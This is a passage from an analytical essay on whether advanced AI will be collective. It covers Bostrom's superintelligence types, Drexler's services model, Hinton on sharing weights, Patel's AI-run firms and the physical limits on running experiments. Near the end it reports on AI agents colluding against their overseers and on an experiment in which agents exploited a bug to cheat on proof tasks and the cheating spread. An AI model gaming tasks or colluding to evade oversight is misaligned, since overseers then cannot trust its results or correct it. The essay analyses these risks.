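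Secure aggregation makes that recovery difficult because the centre can't see which participant sent what. Participants in a federation would probably have to agree in advance to share the cost, for example through a common insurance fund.

Liability is hardest to assign when a team of robots has no centre, because no single party released a shared skill, such as a new grip, to all of them, and a loose network of agents, unlike a firm, has no assets to seize. The simplest rule would make each robot's owner liable for whatever skills the robot accepts from others. This would encourage owners to be careful, but the owner of a small warehouse can't inspect a neural network as thoroughly as the company that trained it. Unless the original developer shares the liability, the cost would fall on the party least able to prevent the harm.

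## Applying the comparison to more advanced AI

The systems compared so far pack boxes, drive cars or answer exam questions. Several writers expect much more capable AI to be collective too, and earlier experiments can test some of their premises. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about AI that far exceeds human abilities.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

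*Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. The whole system must vastly outperform any existing one across many general fields to qualify, according to the EA Forum's entry on the term. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

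Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the others, but that they would suit different tasks at first. A collective is best at work that splits into parts. Digital minds would make good members because people could copy them freely, the copies could have the same goals, and some kinds could share memories.

According to the guide, a fast mind could probably do anything a comparable collective could do, at least as well. A collective has to divide the task and spend resources on communication, and it can't finish a single piece of work as quickly. In the guide's example, a person who works ten times as fast finds a fact online in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one person working at normal speed, depending on how much their search times vary.

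That variation can make a large difference. Suppose each minute of searching has a 10% chance of success, so one person needs ten minutes on average. Ten people searching independently need about 1.5 minutes, which is nearly as good as the one minute needed by one person working ten times as fast. But if the search consists of ten one-minute steps that each depend on the last, ten people still need ten minutes.

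The comparison also leaves out cost. Renting ten times as many chips lets an owner run ten copies of a model, but usually can't make one copy think ten times as fast. A collective may therefore be the practical choice even for tasks that a single fast mind would do better.

### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that AI could become superintelligent as a collection of services. One service might translate and another design circuits, while others would develop new services that people asked for. Together they could do almost any task, although none would need a broad goal of its own.

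The proposal assumes that practical tasks, including those involved in developing AI, have natural limits such as a deadline and a budget. It also assumes that combining specialised abilities works better than training one system on everything. For example, children rarely chase balls across roads but often chase them in playgrounds, so a self-driving car could respond better to a child chasing a ball with a general model of human behaviour than with one trained only on driving.

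Drexler also expected central learning from pooled experience to dominate. N agents gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time a single agent would need, and they share the cost of training. If engineers promptly correct the cause of each new error, a given agent's chance of encountering that error is at most 1/N, or 0.1% in a fleet of 1,000.

The claim about experience follows from simple arithmetic, but skill doesn't necessarily grow as fast as experience. In *SOP*, four robots reached their target only 2.4 times as fast as one. The claim about errors fails if a fault affects many units before anyone can correct it, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

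Ngo, whose essay on collectives the previous section discussed, replied to Drexler in Thinking Complete's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo agreed that services would probably be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single superhuman system existed. But he doubted that they could compete with such a system later, for two main reasons:

- Some tasks don't divide well. While writing the reply, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it constantly. It isn't clear how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay.
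- People use most of the same mental abilities for most tasks. If services also need similar abilities, it would be more efficient to build them into one system.

Ngo objected to having people specify what each part of a system does, because systems trained as a whole were already outperforming hand-designed arrangements. He did not object to systems having parts. Drexler had questioned in his report what it would mean to train one system as a whole on conversation, driving and AI research, since no obvious single objective covers them all. He expected such training to work best for individual services.

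Language models have since given each of them some support. One general network can translate, write code and answer medical questions, so it turned out that many services need the same abilities. But companies adapt these networks to particular jobs with extra training, instructions and tools, and the results look a lot like Drexler's services.

Ngo and Drexler's disagreement about safety is harder to settle. Ngo argued that powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into a competitive system. The system would also need an overseer to assign work to all the services. That overseer would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, so it might be the kind of agent that Drexler wanted to make unnecessary.

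### What identical copies can share

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) offers a different reason to expect collectives. Digital computers keep software separate from hardware, which uses a lot of energy but lets exactly the same network run on many machines. Thousands of copies can each study different data, then share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. A brain's knowledge depends on its own particular connections, so another brain can acquire it only by slowly learning to imitate what the first one says and does.

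Hinton calls digital copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information" in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A person who speaks 150 words a minute, at six characters a word and eight bits a character, transmits 120 bits a second. A 1 Gbit/s link is about 8 million times as fast.

However, this comparison measures bits rather than the lessons they convey. When Duan and colleagues trained π0.5, LoRA matched full training with updates a thirtieth of the size, so most of each full update was unnecessary. A sentence can also be very efficient. For example, "Tilt the lid before you press it" takes a couple of seconds to say and might save a robot dozens of failed attempts.

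Companies routinely train language models by dividing the data among copies and combining their changes, which is direct evidence that Hinton's mechanism works within a single training run. The evidence is weaker for copies that learn separately for a long time. For example, averaging produced poor results with SmolVLA.

Agents can share full records instead, but records can mislead an agent that lacks information the recording agent had. Suppose a robot is always told which of two drawers contains a key, and opens that one. A second robot trains on video of this without the instructions. In every recording, the opened drawer contains the key, so the second robot may learn to open either drawer and then act as if the key must be there. Practice would correct this, because the second robot would find some drawers empty.

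For most deployed language models, the sharing that Hinton describes stops when training ends. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes current models as having frozen weights. This description is recent, since the current version of the report cites results from October 2026. The report also lists continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring skills without losing old ones, as a practical weakness of today's models and a very active area of research.

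A conversation with one copy of a chatbot therefore doesn't normally change the weights of the others. Copies can still learn from each other in two ways. Developers can train the next version on records and other outputs, which takes until the next release. Agents can also save notes, programs and proofs for other agents to read. This works immediately, but only for knowledge that they can write down and find again.

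Companies freeze the weights of these models when they deploy them, but neural networks don't require this. The robots in *SOP* kept receiving new weights as they worked. The objection therefore applies to most chatbots in late 2026 but not to every collective, and it may not apply to chatbots for long.

### Firms made of copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the idea of copying furthest. He imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do almost anything a person can. In his example, copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" absorbs what the copies learn and sends out new, specialised ones. The firm can also copy a whole team that works well, or eventually itself, which human firms can't do because they can't duplicate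 their staff. Patel was only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

Genewein and colleagues make a more cautious case for central coordination. They discuss four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, one of which is for many AIs to form a group that acts as a single agent, such as an automated corporation. By their standard, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

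Human organisations need layers of management partly because nobody can take in everything that thousands of colleagues know. Copies of one AI could have the same goals and exchange far more information than people can, so Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee. They think large groups could also coordinate through markets, but leave open which arrangement would suit which situation.

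Faster communication would probably reduce the number of management layers without removing them. Suppose each of 30,000 copies writes 200 tokens a second and can read 10,000 tokens a second. Both rates are invented. Reading everything once would then take 600 copies. If each reader passes on a summary one hundredth as long, six more copies can read those summaries, and one more can read the summaries those six write. That makes three layers, whereas human managers with ten subordinates each would need five to oversee 30,000 people.

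But the copy at the top would see only a ten-thousandth of the original text. If the summaries left out an important problem in one department, it would know no more about that problem than a human chief executive would. It could question any copy directly, but it would need to know which one to ask.

Patel expects mega-Sundar to avoid much of this loss by sharing internal representations instead of words, or by editing weights to insert a particular insight. No experiment has shown either method working across a whole organisation. Patel also mentions an advantage of keeping communication narrow, since having to write a short message forces the sender to work out what matters.

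Patel argues that copies would have no private interests that conflict with the company's, but that doesn't follow from copying alone. If the company tells each copy to make its own department succeed, the copies may compete for money and computers. Patel does see a conflict between the AI managers and the shareholders, who would know as little about the company as they do now, while the managers would know almost everything.

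Even a perfectly coordinated firm would need outside feedback. Patel expects profits and losses to keep providing it, because a firm that relies on internal plans can drift away from what customers want. This is one reason Patel doesn't think a single firm would inevitably take over the economy.

The number of copies could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient software, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued and each copy needed the same computation, an owner who could run 1,000 copies today could run a million in three years. More capable models may need more computation per copy, which would slow the growth in the number of copies.

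More researchers don't produce proportionally more research. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They argue that a company could add that many AI systems as researchers in hours or weeks, since it would only need more computers. But these systems would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

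### The cost of being alike

Patel cites historical evidence that larger populations come up with more ideas, and expects firms with millions of AIs to benefit in the same way. But the people in those populations had different upbringings and experiences. Copies of one model share many blind spots, so adding more of them soon stops helping, as in the earlier example of estimating the cost of a bridge.

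A group can't easily make up for a concept that none of its members has. Genewein and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could work out general relativity. They suggest that large groups of models might still become superintelligent even if individual models hit such a barrier. This is plausible for problems that people could solve with enough time, but much less so for problems that require the missing concept.

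An owner could make copies more varied by training them on different data or giving them different jobs. But averaging their weights works less well the more they differ, so there is a tradeoff between Hinton's kind of sharing and Patel's supply of new ideas. Pooling records instead of weights partly solves this. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups built from one language model can match the benefits human groups get from specialists. They note that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel.

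The similarity that would make a firm of copies easy to coordinate would also make its members poor checks on one another. Drexler lists conditions that make it easier for AIs to collude against their overseers, including similar histories, similar goals, and repeated decisions that all of them can observe. Patel's firm would meet these conditions. Drexler recommends using diverse systems to propose answers and criticise each other's proposals, since any one critic could expose a deception.

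A 2026 experiment described by Genewein and colleagues suggests that agents in a group don't always act alike. The agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One discovered a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. But some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. They could not stop it because they had no way to punish the cheats or bring in the experimenters.

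### Limits set by physical time

Speed and numbers compare differently when an AI works through robots, because faster chips let it think faster but don't make a dropped box fall faster or glue set sooner. *Superintelligence 5* notes that the outside world would seem very slow to a speed superintelligence. Such a mind could plan a thousand box-packing attempts in a moment, but with one robot it would still have to carry them out one at a time.

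A thousand robots can gather 1,000 robot-hours of experience in an hour. They can't observe a process that takes a month in less than a month. If each of n trials takes time d and N robots can each run one trial at a time, the trials take

d × ⌈n/N⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The result can never be less than d, however many robots there are.

The benefit of adding robots depends on whether the process keeps a robot busy. The table assumes that robots work around the clock and that a glue sample takes ten minutes to prepare.

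| Work | One robot | 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours of packing practice | 42 days | 1 hour |
| Testing 1,000 glues that each take 30 days to set | 37 days | 30 days |
| Testing 1,000 motor designs, each in a robot that runs for 30 days | 82 years | 30 days |

One robot can test the glues almost as quickly as a thousand because it can prepare the next sample while earlier ones set. Shelf space limits the glue test more than the number of robots does. The motor test needs a separate body for every trial, so a large fleet can finish it much faster.

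Experiments that build on each other take longer still. Suppose testing a glue involves three settings, such as temperature, pressure and thickness, with ten possible values each. With ten test stations, experimenters could adjust one setting at a time over three monthly rounds, but they might miss values that work well only in combination. With a thousand stations, they could test every combination in one month. Parallel trials can replace some sequential ones, but only if the experimenters know in advance what to vary.

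Thinking faster helps much less. If a researcher spends a week designing a test and then waits 30 days for the result, each round takes 37 days. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast would design the test in about ten minutes, but the round would still take 30 days, so it would complete only about 1.2 times as many rounds.

Simulation can shorten the wait if the simulator is accurate enough. At 100 times real speed, a 30-day process takes about seven hours, and an owner can run as many simulations at once as the available chips allow. Humanoid's balance controller, which learned entirely in simulation, shows that this can work for some physical skills. But someone has to check the simulator against reality. If nobody has measured how a new glue ages over a month, at least one real sample has to sit for a month before anyone can trust the prediction. Genewein and colleagues doubt that simulations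 of living organisms or the weather can stay precise enough over long periods.

Even an imperfect simulator can help people choose which trials to run. Suppose that 100 of a million possible glues are good. A thousand physical tests, chosen at random, would find a good one only about 10% of the time. If a simulation rejects 99% of the bad glues but keeps 90% of the good ones, a thousand tests of the remaining candidates would still take a month, but they would find about nine good glues on average.

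Physical limits are a good reason to use many robots and pool what they learn, but not a reason to have many separate decision-makers. One central AI could design the trials and learn from every robot's results, as long as each robot could handle fast movements and lost connections on its own.

### Which premises have evidence

| Premise | Who relies on it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People can copy a trained network exactly | Hinton, Patel, Genewein and colleagues | Direct: engineers do this routinely |
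| Copies can combine weight changes during one training run | Hinton | Direct: standard practice for large language models |
| Pooled physical experience improves a shared policy | Drexler | Small systems: fleets of up to 96 robots, with narrow tasks |
| Copies that have learned separately can merge their knowledge | Patel | Small systems, with mixed results |
| A group can outperform its members for the same computation | Genewein and colleagues | Mostly small teams, with results that depend on the task |
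| One central AI can coordinate a large firm of copies | Patel | None |
| Many human-level AIs can form a superintelligence | Bostrom, Genewein and colleagues | None from AI; an analogy with human organisations |
| Successful AI firms can copy themselves and evolve | Patel | None |

The analogy with human organisations holds to some extent. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a large accounting firm can complete more audits than one accountant, and that teaching people a task often takes less effort than letting each of them work it out. It also notes that output often does not grow in proportion to the number of people. Copies of an AI would avoid most of the effort of teaching, but they could still duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

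Before human-level AI exists, researchers could begin to test the prediction that very capable AI will be collective. Genewein and colleagues call for "multi-agent scaling laws", which would describe how a group's ability changes as it grows, and for comparisons between adding copies and enlarging a single model. One such test would divide the same computing budget among one large model, ten medium ones and a hundred small ones, then repeat this at several budgets. If the best number of models rose with the budget on hard, varied tasks, that would support the prediction. If one large model performed best at every budget, the main reasons to use collectives would be to save time, gather physical experience and keep information with separate owners.
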